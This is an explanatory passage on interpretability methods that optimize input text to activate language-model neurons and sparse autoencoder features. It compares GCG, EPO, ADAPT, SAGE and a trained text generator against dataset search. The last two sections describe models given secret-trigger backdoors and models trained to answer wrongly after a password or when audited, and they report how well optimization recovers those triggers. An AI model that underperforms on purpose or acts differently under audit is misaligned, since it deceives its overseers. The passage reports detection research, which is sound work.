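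Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how useful the slopes are for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1024 tokens with the best slopes, a token's rank was a poor predictor of whether swapping it in would help. But the tokens near the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the slopes occasionally led to a very good swap. GCG also gets stuck easily. Runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by about 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

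### Gibberish and the fluency penalty

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of 12 tokens, and only a tiny share of them are readable. The objective has no term that rewards readable text, just as plain activation maximization has no term that rewards images that look like photographs.

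A language model offers a convenient remedy, because it already estimates how probable each token is after the ones before it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, subtract a penalty for improbable text:

maximize over t: f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens), summed over the n tokens.

The average of −ln p is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. The objective has the same form as f(x) − λR(x) for images, but R comes from a model trained on real text, so the penalty resembles a learned image prior more than a hand-made one. Suppose a swap raises the activation by 2 and the cross-entropy by 1.5. With λ = 1, the objective rises by 0.5 and the search keeps the swap. With λ = 2, the objective falls by 1 and the search rejects it.

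The penalty shares a weakness with image priors, since the most probable input can be unlike any typical input. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) notes that text with very low cross-entropy often repeats one word.

### Trading activation for fluency

The best λ varies from unit to unit, so Thompson and colleagues' algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses several at once. It keeps eight texts of 12 tokens, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it uses the gradient to make 32 altered copies of each text, then for each λ keeps the best of all 256 copies. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the texts, which helps it escape local peaks. After 300 rounds, the texts range from fluent to strongly activating.

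This table shows part of one series for Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. The algorithm searched for text that would make the model predict "dog" as the next word, and rejected any text that contained "dog". The score is the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit for any other token. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so lower values mean more fluent text.

| Score for "dog" | Perplexity | Text |
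|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6718 | "canine not running", code symbols, "shown standing1" |

The most detailed case is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases that introduce an example. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times and compared the results with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for short passages from the Pile, the optimized texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset passages. One fairly fluent text, which ended in "so for example", reached 7.34. A much less fluent text had the highest activation, 10.16.

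The optimized texts also differed in content, showing that the neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and especially to combinations such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. A dataset search would probably miss such combinations because people rarely write them.

Other results are less favorable to EPO. The highest activation for this neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so a single run can be badly misleading. Many texts that activate the neuron below 5 have nothing to do with examples. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO beat the best dataset passage, but the researchers still could not work out what the neuron detects. They also compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values overall,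 but among texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset did slightly better. Much of EPO's advantage for these directions therefore came from text that people would not write.

### Scores on sparse autoencoder features

*ContextBench* extended the comparison to 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues chose features that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. They also built two variants of EPO that can change many tokens at once:

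- EPO-Assist shows the current texts to the language model GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds the variations it writes to the search.
- EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, plus a random selection of the rest. A second model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, then replaces the others.

They compared these with top dataset examples from Neuronpedia, a website that lists features with examples and automatic descriptions. As another baseline, they used GPT-4o alone to write a strongly activating text from those examples and the description. The table covers 102 features of the Gemma model and includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. An activation of 1 equals the highest activation in the dataset.

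| Source of the text | Average activation | Features on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |

The limit of 9 is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8100. The last text in the table for "dog" would pass if both models gave similar perplexities. Thompson and colleagues treated only texts below 6 as resembling the training data. The scores show that optimization finds inputs that produce much stronger activations than those in the dataset, but they don't show that these inputs read like ordinary writing.

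Some of EPO's texts corrected wrong impressions of what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia's description of one feature misled GPT-4o, but EPO's texts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". The top dataset examples for another feature suggested recent celebrities, but EPO's texts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency matters at all. Their method, ADAPT, has the language model extend many short texts and keeps those that activate the feature most. It then alternates between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps to which the language model assigns high probability, while keeping three groups of texts separate so that they do not all converge on the same phrase. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of them, EPO on 79%, and BEAST, a search without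 gradients, on 84%. EPO's poor result may be partly because it ran for 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original EPO experiments.

Three raters then judged texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not noticeably improve the ratings, while ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. Among GCG's texts, those with higher activations tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that strong activation is a better sign of a readable pattern than fluency.

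But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, so they were looking for a known pattern in the text, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Only texts that match the dataset can get the highest score, so a text that revealed a new trigger could get at most a 4. ADAPT also uses fluency constraints, since it starts from text to which the model assigns high probability and adds a penalty later in the search.

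### Writing a text, measuring it and revising

A language model can also do the searching. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads a feature's ten most activating dataset examples and proposes several explanations. It writes a test sentence for each explanation, receives the activation the sentence produces, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The method needs no gradients, and the sentences read normally because a language model wrote them.

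Unlike a list of top examples, the tests can include text that is similar to those examples but doesn't activate the feature. Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which coordinate simultaneous tasks, but not to the sentence "He turned the lock on the door."

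Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features in each of four layers of three language models. In the first test, a language model wrote new sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeded if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the top ten examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 59% for SAGE and 30% for Neuronpedia. In the second test, a language model used the description to predict activations on dataset text that neither method had used, and its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The second test is probably fairer, because SAGE chooses its explanations by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, much as the first test does.

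*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task: an AI agent is given a description of a concept and must find the matching feature. The agent can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time, see which features they activate, and revise the texts before choosing a feature.

### Training a model to write activating text

All these methods start a new search for every unit. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write activating text for any direction v in one of its layers. The copy receives v as an extra input and writes a text x. The original model then reads x, and the copy's reward is

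s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over the tokens t in the text,

where hₜ(x) is the layer's activations at token t. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and real text, then from this reward. After training, it needs only to write. Producing 64 texts with it took 1/82 of the computing time of GCG and 1/280 of that of EPO.

Even without an explicit fluency penalty, the generated texts were about as fluent as real ones. In one test, the target directions were the model's own activations on passages it had not seen in training. One generated text had an average similarity of 0.80 to the target, while the best passage from a search of 10 million tokens had 0.60. That is a small collection, however, and the search result improved by about 0.025 each time the collection doubled. If this continued, a search of about 2.5 billion tokens would match the generated text.

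The best of eight generated texts activated 89% of 512 sparse autoencoder features but exceeded the dataset's highest activation on only about 30%, compared with 95% to 97% for the EPO methods in *ContextBench*. The reward measures similarity of direction rather than activation, and the two studies used different models and features, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap also suggests that optimized text exceeds the dataset's highest activation much less often when it has to read like ordinary writing.

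### Why dataset examples remain the usual choice

Cardoso and colleagues call dataset search the standard approach for language models, mainly because one pass through a collection can find examples for thousands of features at once. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so the 16,384 features of a single Gemma autoencoder would take 15 days. One EPO run tests about 77,000 texts, or 920,000 tokens. If we ignore the gradient computations, searching 500 million tokens takes as much computation as optimizing text for about 540 units, so the two methods' computing needs compare much as they do for images.

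Dataset examples also lead to better descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from either dataset examples or generated texts, then tested whether another model could use the description to recognize new passages that activate the feature. Descriptions from dataset examples identified 71% of these passages, and those from generated texts only 38%. The descriptions from generated texts were specific but too narrow. The generated texts themselves were less varied, with the equivalent of 2.2 distinct texts in a set of eight, compared with 2.9 for dataset examples. Choosing the most varied generated texts did not close the gap, so lack of variety may not be the whole reason.

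### Directions that a dataset illustrates poorly

Optimized text has been more useful for directions that don't come from a dictionary of features. One such direction is a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made steering vectors for 334 concepts and asked a language model to identify each vector's concept from ten options after reading eight texts. The model was right 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% with passages from 10 million tokens of web text.

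They also trained small additions to the model's weights, each making it produce certain words after a secret trigger. For the 32 additions triggered by an ordinary word, 85% of the texts generated from the direction the addition writes into the model contained one of the secret output words. Dataset search rarely found these words. The triggers were harder to recover. When the trigger was an ordinary word, 69% of the generated texts contained it, compared with 49% of the passages from dataset search. When it was a three-digit code, none of the generated texts did, compared with 5% of the passages.

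*ContextBench* shows how much such a search depends on the choice of unit. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly after a password, then used EPO to find text that made a wrong answer more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, probably because part of a password has no effect, so a partly correct guess scores no better than a wrong one. EPO also failed when the trigger was any sign that someone was auditing the model. The researchers then used known examples to find a direction inside the model that detects this trigger, and optimized text for that direction instead. The model answered wrongly after nearly 100% of the new texts.
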